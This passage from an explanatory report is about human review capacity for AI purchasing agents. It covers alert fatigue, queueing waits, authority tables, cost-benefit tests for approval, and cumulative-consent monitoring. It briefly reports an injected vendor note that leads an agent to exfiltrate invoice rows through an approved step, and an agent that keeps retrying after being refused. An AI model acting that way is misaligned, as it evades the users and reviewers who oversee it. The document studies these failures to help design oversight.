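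Bloomberg and FactSet seem far more complete by the same method, but the method can't detect suppliers that nobody has disclosed. For large firms in three industries, Culot and colleagues found that 43% of the suppliers on either list were on both, 40% were only in Bloomberg, and 17% were only in FactSet and Mergent. The formula then gives an estimate of 16 missing suppliers for every 100 listed. Both companies work from the same public disclosures, so an undisclosed supplier is missing from both lists and doesn't affect the estimate. Mergent doesn't provide a third independent source, because it gets its data from FactSet.

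## Matching alerts and approvals to the time experts have

An agent with a good map can identify which events affect the company's suppliers. But even an accurate agent can raise more alerts than its human reviewers have time to check.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the pump maker's agent screens 1,000 events a day, of which 1%, or ten, really affect the company. It detects 95% of those ten and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990. In this invented example, the number of alerts in a day is

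10 × 0.95 + 990 × 0.05 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59.

Only 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or 16%, are real, because the base rate (the share of all events that are relevant) is low. In AlMahri and colleagues' test, 23 of 30 events were relevant. With that mix, about 98% of the same agent's alerts would be real. A vendor could honestly report the 98% figure even if five out of six alerts were false in daily use.

At 12 minutes each, the 59 alerts take 11.8 hours to check. The pump maker's two analysts can each spend six hours a day on reviews, so together they have 12 minutes left to approve any resulting orders. Improving the detection rate to find all ten relevant events would hardly change this, adding only half an alert a day. Halving the false alarm rate to 2.5% would cut the total to about 34 alerts and 6.9 hours.

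### Why waiting times climb so steeply

A manager might think that using 11.8 of 12 hours is efficient. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output, and it shows why such a full schedule is a problem:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the available review time that the alerts take up, and c measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). If c is 1, the middle factor is also 1. Two analysts who share a queue work roughly like one analyst who needs six minutes per alert, which gives these waits:

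| Share of review time in use | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1.9 hours |
| 98.3% (11.8 of 12 hours) | 59 | 5.9 hours |

The last wait is almost a full day of review time. These are long-run averages, and an alert that arrives overnight waits longer still.

The spare time matters because analysts can only clear a backlog in it. If one analyst is ill for a day, the other checks 30 of the 59 alerts and leaves 29. When both are back, they have time for one extra alert a day, so they need about 29 working days to catch up. If each review took just 15 seconds longer, the work would exceed 12 hours a day and the queue would keep growing. Disruptions also come in clusters, which lengthens the wait further. An earthquake can set off dozens of alerts in an hour.

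Planning with average review times can also hide longer waits. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, which uses illustrative figures rather than workplace data, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI help, a person spends half an hour on review, but 15% of the tasks come back later for more than two hours of correction. The average time per task, including corrections, falls to 0.85 hours, yet tasks wait longer than before unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time. The pump maker should therefore count the hours a buyer spends undoing a wrongly approved order as part of the review workload.

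*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, compares the wait for review with the time in which a company can still undo an action. If the seal maker accepts cancellations for two hours and the buyer looks at the order after 5.9 hours, her review comes too late. The company must then add reviewers, send them fewer cases or block that kind of action. It therefore needs to know how many reviewers are available before it can write its escalation rules, which set out what goes to a person.

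### Whether more approvals can make a company less safe

Long queues also change how carefully people check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer examines a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

When the queue is long, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a draft needs a higher chance of error to justify a check. In the paper's worked example, this threshold rises from 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common, and the reviewer now passes a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it. In this model, skipping the check is a sensible use of her limited time rather than a result of fatigue or carelessness.

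Approval fatigue is a different problem, in which reviewers scrutinize requests less after receiving many of them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that this fatigue means sending more actions to a reviewer can let more dangerous ones through. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and labelled 83 as needing approval or a block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%.

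| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions to escalate for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating every action was worse than escalating about two thirds of them. More capacity helped at least as much as a better threshold. For a reviewer who tires after 25 actions, the best threshold cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 57% to 42%, and doubling her capacity cut it to 22%.

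Turan measured none of this on people. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan says the result follows from it. Even the test of whether reviewers agree on what is risky used three language model personas, one of which rated 87 actions safe and another only 45. The set of actions is also deliberately hard, with two dangerous actions for every safe one.

The argument depends on how well the agent's risk scores identify bad actions. In an invented example, a buyer at the pump maker reviews 60 proposed orders a day, ten of them wrong, and tires after 25, as in Turan's middle case. If she reviews all 60 in random order, she catches 7.9 of the ten on average. If she sees only the 30 riskiest and nine of the wrong orders are among them, she catches 8.9. But if only seven are among them, she catches 6.9, fewer than if she had reviewed everything. The two approaches catch about the same number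 when eight of the wrong orders are in the riskiest 30. A company that doesn't know how well its agent ranks risk therefore can't assume that fewer approvals will be safer.

The largest test on people comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automated check will replace most approval prompts in the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

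That drop is consistent with approval fatigue. However, testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a buyer who is responsible for her budget may be more careful. An automated check that recognises a destructive command may not recognise an unsuitable seal maker.

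Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no benefit from showing people fewer prompts. The study had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action blocked 60% of the unwanted ones. When a model first approved eight harmless actions, people saw ten prompts and blocked 54%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts and blocked 40%, mostly because they approved the unwanted actions when asked. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for anyone to tire, so the study can't rule out that fatigue matters over a working day. It does suggest that people don't automatically check each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them.

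Doctors and nurses have worked with computer alerts for longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who typically received over 4,000 care reminders a year. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the number of patients or visits made no difference, and newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over the months. These last two findings fit poorly with Turan's model, in which a reviewer simply wears out. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure, since doctors are right to dismiss useless reminders. The evidence for removing pointless and repeated requests is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular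 daily limit.

### Oversight saturation

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. Agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow, and the volume grows with every agent a company adds. Reviewers begin to trust the output too readily (automation bias), approve by reflex, and may stop engaging with the work. Eventually they can lose the skills needed to judge it. Reid and colleagues warn that all of this can be happening long before anything visibly goes wrong.

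Some people give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent take any action without asking for approval. Staff in some hospitals have similarly disabled alarms on patient monitors on purpose, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a research review that also found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts.

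Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. When a reviewer's load exceeds that maximum, they say the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep their skills. Their report is a framework rather than an experiment, and it doesn't specify how many reviews are too many.

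### Five ways to reduce the load, and their costs

The pump maker could hire a third analyst, which would cut the average wait from 5.9 hours to about eight minutes. The next table shows its options if it keeps two analysts. All the figures are invented, and each row changes only one thing.

| Change | Alerts reviewed a day | Hours of review | Average wait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 11.8 | 5.9 hours | |
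| Merge 15 duplicate alerts | 44 | 8.8 | 17 minutes | Analysts may overlook an update |
| Review the most urgent quarter first | 59 | 11.8 | 8 minutes for that quarter, 7.8 hours for the rest | Errors in the map distort the ranking |
| Raise the alert threshold | 28 | 5.7 | 5 minutes | One more missed event a day |
| Give each analyst her own specialty, cutting reviews to 9 minutes | 59 | 8.9 | 25 minutes | Nobody covers for an absent specialist |
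| Cap each analyst at 25 alerts | 50 | 10 | Grows every day | Nine alerts a day go unreviewed |

**Merging duplicates** is the best place to start. An agent may raise separate alerts for a port strike, the port's closure and three delayed ships, although a buyer would treat them as one problem. The clinicians' records, in which about a quarter of reminders were repeats, suggest that repetition also makes people less responsive. But if alerts are merged, an analyst who dismisses the first report of a small fire may never see a later report that the plant will be closed for months. A merged alert should return to the queue when the expected outage gets longer or another supplier is affected. The agent also needs to match alerts by plant rather than by owner, or it will merge fires at two different sites.

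**Ranking** should combine exposure with the time left to act. Exposure is what the company would lose, such as the number of pumps it couldn't build. The time left is how long the stock will last minus how long a replacement takes to arrive. If the pump maker has five weeks of seals and new ones take four weeks to arrive, the buyer has one week to decide. If it has 12 weeks of motor housings and new ones take three weeks, she has nine. Both parts go into every pump, so the seals come first because they leave her less time. Ranking doesn't reduce the work, and it makes less urgent alerts wait longer. The agent has to recalculate the order every day, because an alert that can wait nine weeks now will be urgent in eight. It will also rank an alert too low if the map is missing the link that makes it serious.

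**Raising the alert threshold** means the agent reports an event only when it is more confident that the event matters. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 5% to 2% but also cuts detection from 95% to 85%. The daily total is then 8.5 real alerts and 19.8 false ones. The agent now misses 1.5 relevant events a day instead of 0.5, or 375 instead of 125 in a year of 250 working days. The analysts save 6.1 hours a day, or about six hours for each additional missed event. That saving justifies missing an event that would delay a box of labels, but not one that would stop the assembly line. The company can keep a low threshold for parts it can't build a pump without and raise it for the rest.

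The higher threshold could help analysts recognise more real events if having more time improves their judgement. They would have to recognise at least 12% more of the real alerts they see to make up for the ones they no longer receive (9.5/8.5 = 1.12). An analyst can check a few events just below the threshold each week to find out what the agent is discarding. Checking a random sample of everything discarded would be far less efficient, because ten a day would take two hours and turn up about four missed events a year.

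**Routing by expertise** sends an alert about metals to the person who buys metals. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, staff linked fatigue to alerts that didn't fit their role or came at the wrong moment. Specialists may also work faster, but with two separate queues, one analyst could sit idle while alerts piled up for the other. If reviews still took 12 minutes, this would double the average wait to 11.8 hours. The wait in the table is shorter only because each review takes three minutes less. A sensible compromise is to send each alert to the specialist first and pass it to a colleague if it hasn't been reviewed after a set time.

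**A daily cap** protects the reviewer but doesn't make the remaining work disappear. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that have to review large amounts of AI output, sets out the arithmetic:

tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + new work − cap

The result can't fall below zero. With a cap of 25 alerts per analyst, the pump maker's backlog grows by nine a day, or 45 in a working week. If the company merges duplicates first, 44 alerts arrive each day and both analysts stay under the cap.

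There is little evidence on where to set the limit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a medical review, cites a study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those with fewer than 10. The nurses judged their own vigilance, and checking a drug warning is very different from linking a fire to a seal maker. The pump maker will have to find its own limit by watching how its analysts' work changes on busy days.

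### Signs of overload

A growing queue is the most obvious sign that reviewers have more alerts than they have time for. The age of the oldest alert is more informative than the number waiting, especially when a ranking keeps pushing the same alerts to the back. Reviewers can also keep the queue short by reading less, so a company should look at review times alongside the queue. If one of the two analysts is ill and no backlog has built up by evening, the other must have cut her reviews from 12 minutes to about six.

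Approvals in batches are another warning sign. Ten approvals within a minute, just before lunch or at the end of the day, suggest that the reviewer didn't read most of them. But a buyer may also have studied ten related orders together before approving them all. The system's record of when she opened each order, and for how long, will usually show which happened.

A rising approval rate may mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its proposals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee also described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals. In a purchasing department, such an agent would add proposals to the queue each time a buyer said no, so it would help to count how many are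 new versions of ones she has already rejected.

Reid and colleagues' measures include the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item and the share of proposals that reviewers overrule. The pump maker should decide in advance what to do when these figures worsen. It might, for example, pause all low-ranked alerts if an urgent one has waited more than a day, or if the typical review has taken less than six minutes for two days running. Without such a rule, analysts who are already behind must decide whether to slow the agent down.

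## Deciding which actions need approval

When reviewers can't check everything an agent does, a company has to choose which actions they should review. It records these choices in an authority table, which lists what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. The best time to write the table is before a disruption, because a buyer whose assembly line is about to stop will be tempted to approve any action that might bring in parts.

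### Sorting the usual fixes

The usual fixes are to expedite freight (pay for faster transport), reroute goods through another port or carrier, raise safety stock (the spare parts a company keeps for emergencies), split an order between suppliers, or replace a supplier. This table sorts these fixes for the pump maker, using invented values.

| Fix | Value at risk | Reversible until | Legal exposure | Novelty | Time to decide |
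|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expediting freight | $15,000 | The goods leave | Low | Low, happens weekly | Hours |
| Rerouting | $50,000 | Loading begins | Customs rules and sanctions along the new route | Higher with a new carrier | A day |
| Raising safety stock | $30,000 | The supplier ships, though the parts remain usable | Low | Low | Weeks |
| Splitting an order | $60,000 | The second supplier starts production | Minimum quantities in the first contract | Low between current suppliers | A week |
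| Replacing a supplier | $2 million | The old supplier sells its capacity to others | Termination terms, import bans, product certificates | High | One or two weeks |

The value at risk is what a mistake could cost, which may be far more than the price of the order. A $4,000 batch of seals in the wrong material could ruin pumps worth many times that. Novelty matters because nobody has past results that show how often the agent gets an unfamiliar action wrong.

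*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by two of these criteria, reversibility and impact. It applies prohibitions first, then permissions for low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. An action that nobody foresaw therefore waits for review, whereas it would run without approval if the company had listed only the actions that need it. The paper also warns against making the categories too detailed, because somebody has to keep them up to date.

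The company must also decide where to enforce the table. *Think Before You Act* puts the rules in the agent's own reasoning, in four layers that cover the whole company, one workflow, one agent and the current situation. An action has to satisfy all four. The paper acknowledges, however, that a language model can reach different verdicts on the same request and that text planted by an outsider can mislead it. The purchasing system should therefore enforce the table by rejecting any order that lacks a required approval. The agent's own check is still useful because it can spot a problem before a request reaches anyone.

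### When a review pays for itself

Legal prohibitions apply whatever they cost. For everything else, a company can compare what a review saves with what it costs, using seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- d, the catch rate, or the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop
- L, the loss from a wrong action
- c, the cost of the reviewer's time
- w, the cost of the delay
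- f, the wrongful block rate, or the share of good actions that reviewers stop or spoil
- B, the loss from a blocked good action

Without a review, the average loss per action is p·L. With one, reviewers still miss a share 1 − d of the wrong actions, which costs p·(1 − d)·L. The company also pays c and w every time, and sometimes loses B because a reviewer blocked a good action. The total is

p·(1 − d)·L + c + w + (1 − p)·f·B

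Review pays when this total is less than p·L, which simplifies to

p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the loss that reviewers prevent. If delay costs nothing and there are no wrongful blocks, the inequality reduces to Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold.

The next table works through three invented cases. In each, the pump maker's reviewers catch 70% of wrong actions and block 5% of good ones.

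| | Expedited freight | Replacing a supplier | Changing carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong (p) | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Loss from a wrong action (L) | $15,000 | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Reviewer's time (c) | $60 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Delay (w) | $400 | $20,000 | $1,600 |
| Loss from a blocked good action (B) | $2,000 | $200,000 | $13,000 |
| **Loss prevented by review** | **$420** | **$140,000** | **$2,800** |
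| **Cost of review** | **$556** | **$30,500** | **$2,298** |
| Catch rate needed to break even | 93% | 15% | 57% |

For expedited freight, review prevents 0.04 × 0.7 × $15,000 = $420 in losses. It costs $60 + $400 + 0.96 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $556, so the agent should book the shipment without individual review. A buyer can still check a sample afterwards, when waiting costs nothing. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this later review as one of three common patterns, along with approval beforehand and a halt when the agent detects a risk. If more than about 5.3% of bookings are wrong, review beforehand prevents more in losses than it costs. The buyer would need to check about 900 shipments to reliably distinguish a 5.3% error rate from 4%, so her sample will reveal only a large increase in errors.

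Replacing a supplier clearly needs approval. The company replaces suppliers too rarely to know p, but review is worth its cost even if only 2.3% of the agent's proposed replacements are wrong. Review could still fail if reviewers are inattentive. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate review would cost $30,500 and prevent only $27,200 in losses. Coding commands are very different from supplier contracts, but the comparison shows that inattentive review can cost more than it saves, even for a $2 million decision.

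Whether to review carrier changes is a close call. Review saves money only if reviewers catch more than about 57% of wrong proposals, and the assumed 70% is a guess until the company tests its own staff with planted mistakes. The result also depends on how long proposals wait for review. If the $1,600 delay cost represents a four-hour wait at $400 an hour, the 5.9-hour wait at the pump maker's overloaded review desk would cost $2,360. The total cost would then rise to $3,058, and review would no longer save money.

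The loss L should include only what the company would save by stopping the action. If the old supplier's plant has burned down, blocking a bad replacement still leaves the pump maker short of seals, so losses from that shortage don't count. The test also uses averages, so a 10% chance of losing $2 million counts as a $200,000 loss. A small firm that couldn't survive losing the full $2 million should pay for review even when it costs more than the average loss it would prevent.

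A replacement also takes many steps, and the inequality doesn't show which of them a person should check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, weigh the time a check takes against the time it takes to redo work when a mistake is found late. They had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks, with checks either only at the end or at intervals set by their model. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Participants could correct a mistake and run the steps again, which a buyer can't do with an order the supplier has already accepted. At the pump maker, the buyer could check the shortlist of seal makers before the agent asks for quotes.

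### If nobody answers in time

Every approval request needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an approved action continues, a rejected one ends, and an unanswered one either ends or stays on hold, as the company chooses. The paper doesn't offer the option of letting an unanswered action go ahead, which is sometimes better because a fix that arrives too late is worthless.

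With no reviewer available, the company is choosing between an unreviewed action and none at all. Going ahead costs p·L on average, and doing nothing costs (1 − p)·B, so the agent should go ahead if

(1 − p)·B > p·L

For the carrier change, the expected cost of doing nothing is 0.92 × $13,000 = $11,960, and the expected cost of going ahead is 0.08 × $50,000 = $4,000. The agent should ask for approval, then book the new carrier at the last moment if nobody replies. For the new supplier, doing nothing costs $180,000 and going ahead costs $200,000, so the order should wait. That difference is too small to rely on, so the agent should send the request to a deputy well before the deadline.

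Letting the agent proceed when a reviewer doesn't respond carries risks that the formula leaves out. It changes the reviewer's role from approving actions (human in the loop) to vetoing them (human on the loop), and a busy reviewer may learn to let requests expire. It also makes fraud easier, since a bogus request sent late on a Friday would go through without review. The pump maker should allow it only for carriers it has already vetted, and should count expired requests as unreviewed actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes a similar point about approvals given as a formality, which leave an agent with more autonomy than the company's policy states.

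While an order is held for approval, the price, the stock or the supplier's status may change. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs an approval token, a digital record of consent, for orders above a threshold. In one of its failure cases, the agent uses an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a company that isn't an approved supplier. In another, the token doesn't record who approved the order or what the situation was at the time. An approval should therefore name the approver, cover one exact order and expire when the supplier's quote does.

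### Small first orders

Delay is the largest cost of reviewing a new supplier, and a company can often avoid most of it by dividing the action into stages. Suppose the second seal maker will reserve production capacity for ten days for $3,000. If the choice of supplier is wrong, the pump maker loses the $3,000. Reviewing the reservation would prevent only 0.10 × 0.7 × $3,000 = $210 in losses. The buyer's time and a short delay would soon cost that much, so the agent can make the reservation without approval.

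The buyer then has ten days to call the supplier, ask where its rings come from and test a few sample seals in a pump. If the reservation cuts the cost of delay from $20,000 to $2,000, it saves $15,000 after the fee (all figures are invented). Testing the samples should also raise her catch rate, because a leaking seal is better evidence than anything in the agent's report.

The reservation must lapse unless somebody confirms it. If it turns into a full order on the eleventh day, an unanswered request will commit the company to the purchase it wanted to review. A supplier may also refuse to hold capacity during a shortage, when other customers are offering firm orders. The pump maker could then place a small order that it can afford to waste, or one it can cancel until production starts.

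The pump maker can now fill in its authority table:

| Fix | Agent alone | Needs approval from | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expediting freight | Up to $15,000 with a current carrier | Buyer | Hold |
| Rerouting | New route, same carrier, approved countries | Logistics manager, for a change of carrier | Go ahead at the booking deadline if the carrier is already vetted |
| Raising safety stock | Up to two extra weeks of a standard part | Buyer | Cancel |
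| Splitting an order | Between current suppliers, within contract minimums | Buyer | Leave the original order in place |
| Replacing a supplier | Reservation of up to $3,000 that lapses by itself | Head of purchasing | Ask the deputy after a day, then hold |
| Anything else | Nothing | Head of purchasing | Hold |

The agent may never buy from a company under sanctions, change a supplier's bank details or edit the table. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sets similar limits. Its purchasing agent places routine reorders on its own, but a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director, who sees the terms, the evidence about the supplier and the rule that requires her review.

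### What several permitted orders add up to

A table like this checks one action at a time. Suppose the agent may also place orders under $10,000 with an approved backup seal maker. Over three weeks it places six orders for $9,000 each, and the old seal maker gets none. Each order is within the rules, but together they move $54,000 of business and replace a supplier without anyone's approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the limit, since each order may be a reasonable response to that day's shortage.

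Different fixes for the same disruption can also add up. After the fire at the powder plant, the agent might expedite 600 seals, add 600 to the safety stock and order 600 from a second supplier. At one seal per pump, those 1,800 seals are two months' supply. Three different people may have approved the three actions, each of which was sensible on its own.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in data handling. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who sees only the last step.

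The proposed remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records each tool the agent uses and traces every file to its sources. Before an important action, a monitor determines the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, then compares it with the user's original instruction. The monitor labels the action "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown". The reviewer sees the original instruction word for word, the exact action, and a statement of what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. The screen doesn't show the monitor's verdict, so the reviewer still has to judge the action.

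Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions about email, documents or purchasing, and half of the proposals broke the user's instructions. The next table shows the results as catch rates and wrongful block rates.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | Wrongful block rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
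| Exact action | Also the precise details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | Also the user's instruction and every earlier step in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, linked to the outcome | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this may be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. The ledger gave no advantage where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, which is where a cumulative view should help most. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

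The wrongful block rate rose with the catch rate, which affects the review test. With the ordinary prompt's figures in the carrier case, review prevents $1,800 in losses and costs $2,697. With the ledger's figures, it prevents $3,033 and costs $3,394. Review costs more than it saves in both cases because, even with the better screen, people blocked 14.2% of good actions instead of the assumed 5%. People who know that many requests are bad may be more suspicious than a buyer who sees one bad proposal in twelve, so both the catch rate and the wrongful block rate could be lower in a real purchasing department.

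Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without a reviewer. In 240 runs designed to provoke a violation, two agents built on small language models carried out 110 forbidden actions without the block and 13 with it. With the block, they completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks, down from 214. When the researchers withheld part of the records, one agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks, because the monitor also blocked every action it labeled "unknown". The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person and clearly stating what evidence is missing.

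A purchasing department can apply the principle, although its orders add up by quantity and money rather than through the contents of a file. The system should keep running totals for each supplier, part and disruption, and check each new order against those totals as well as its own row in the table. The sixth order to the backup seal maker would then go to the head of purchasing as a replacement. Records will be incomplete here too. If a buyer orders 600 seals by telephone and doesn't enter them, the total will be wrong and the agent may order them again.

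Approving a plan can be simpler than approving its parts. The head of purchasing could agree to buy up to 900 extra seals from two named suppliers by the end of the month, and the agent could place the orders within that plan. *Agent-Native Applications* also covers patterns over time. If an agent repeatedly comes close to revealing confidential information when negotiating with new suppliers, or keeps accepting unusually thin margins, the company lowers the agent's limits or requires review for all new suppliers.

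### How Flowr selects orders for review

*Flowr* shows how a company might choose cases for review in daily restocking, which involves too many orders to study each one closely. Its six agents forecast demand, watch stock, draft purchase orders, deal with suppliers, plan deliveries to stores and report exceptions. One manager supervises them through a single chat interface. She approves purchase orders and delivery plans, and the ordering agent marks the items that need a closer look.

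The agent's instructions set numerical triggers for those marks. It must flag a product if confidence in the demand forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average. In a published example, it drafted orders worth $30,203 for eight products and flagged two. It flagged a $7,810 order for rice because the usual supplier's reliability had fallen to 0.71 and the alternative cost 10.9% more, and a $399 order for avocados because a promotion had pushed demand 52% above average.

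These triggers measure how uncertain an order is but don't account for how much a mistake would cost. Even if the avocado order had a 50% chance of being wrong and the whole $399 was at stake, a reviewer with a 70% catch rate would prevent about $140 in expected losses. That may not cover her time and the risk of empty shelves during a promotion. Meanwhile, $8,415 of dairy orders from one supplier went unflagged. They were probably fine, but a trigger that combined uncertainty with value would direct the manager's attention better.

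The paper also leaves unclear whether the manager approves an order before it goes out. It states that no supplier order is confirmed without explicit human validation, but it also describes draft orders going to the supplier agent for transmission and "simultaneously" to the manager for approval. If the supplier agent sends an order at once, a farmer may start picking before the manager rejects it. The supplier agent should not be able to send anything until the system has recorded her approval.

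Experienced supply chain managers rated the agents' draft purchase orders 4.7 out of 5 and their draft delivery plans 4.6. These high ratings don't show whether a manager would have caught a bad draft.

### The dispute over approving single actions

Some practitioners think approval of individual actions has no future. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points out that companies will soon run thousands of agents. At a security conference in March, Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, called a human in the loop "just too slow" against an attack by AI agents. Witts (2026) reports his remark in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, along with a warning that a breach can take as little as thirty seconds.

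In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the network equipment company Extreme Networks objects on other grounds. He argues that reviewing every action doesn't create accountability, because approval becomes a ritual and nobody can later establish who was responsible. He wants people to judge outcomes and check that the agent stayed within its limits. But he warns that without proper limits, small delegations can add up to something nobody agreed to, which is how the pump maker lost its seal maker in the example of the six orders.

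Others want a named person to be responsible for every consequential action. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says an agent can make routine decisions, such as package routing, by rule, but a person should review exceptions and must decide legal or ethical matters. He wants the company to name who is responsible and let that person stop the agent without being penalised. Security leaders quoted in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) also call for human oversight of high-risk actions. ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* describes a stricter rule, under which an agent must wait for a person's cryptographic signature before making a financial transfer, leaving a record that auditors can check.

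Surveys don't settle which side companies favour. The TechRadar article cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to take humans out of the loop within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a move the other way. Among companies with autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live software on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. That is a surprisingly large fall for one month, and some of it may come from differences in who responded.

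The two sides are mostly talking about different actions. In cyber defence, a minute's delay can do more harm than the mistake a reviewer might catch, so the inequality favours letting the agent act. The pump maker has five weeks of seals in stock and replaces perhaps two suppliers a year, so it can have a named person approve each replacement, which would be worthwhile even if that person caught only a modest share of mistakes. The critics of individual approval are right about expedited freight, but their case is weaker where they would rely on people to step in afterwards, since 56% of respondents to ISACA's poll didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident.

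Carrier changes remain a matter of judgement, and for these Leiva's condition about penalties may matter more than the formula. If the head of logistics gets blamed for every late shipment but never for choosing a bad carrier, she will approve whatever the agent proposes.

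## What the approver needs to see

An authority table sends each proposal to the right person, but she can judge it only if she sees the right facts. Suppose the pump maker's agent proposes replacing the seal maker because a strike has closed a quarry at the far end of the seal maker's supply chain. The head of purchasing wants to know why. People use the word "explanation" for four different things that she might get in reply:

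| Kind of explanation | What she would see | How she can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The customs record that links a sand processor to the quarry | Open the record and read the entry |
| Calculation | The inputs and weights behind the seal maker's risk score | Redo the sum and question the inputs |
| What-if comparison | The cost of keeping the seal maker, splitting the order or replacing it | Change an assumption and run it again |
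| Written reasons | A paragraph in which the agent argues for replacement | Compare it with the sources, calculation and comparison |

A paragraph explaining the agent's recommendation is the easiest thing for the approver to read, but a language model will write one as easily for a bad recommendation as for a good one.

### The calculation behind a risk score

In the system that AlMahri and colleagues built, ordinary program code calculates each Tier 1 supplier's risk score:

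score = 0.35 × exposure breadth + 0.25 × dependency ratio + 0.20 × downstream criticality + 0.10 × centrality + 0.10 × exposure depth

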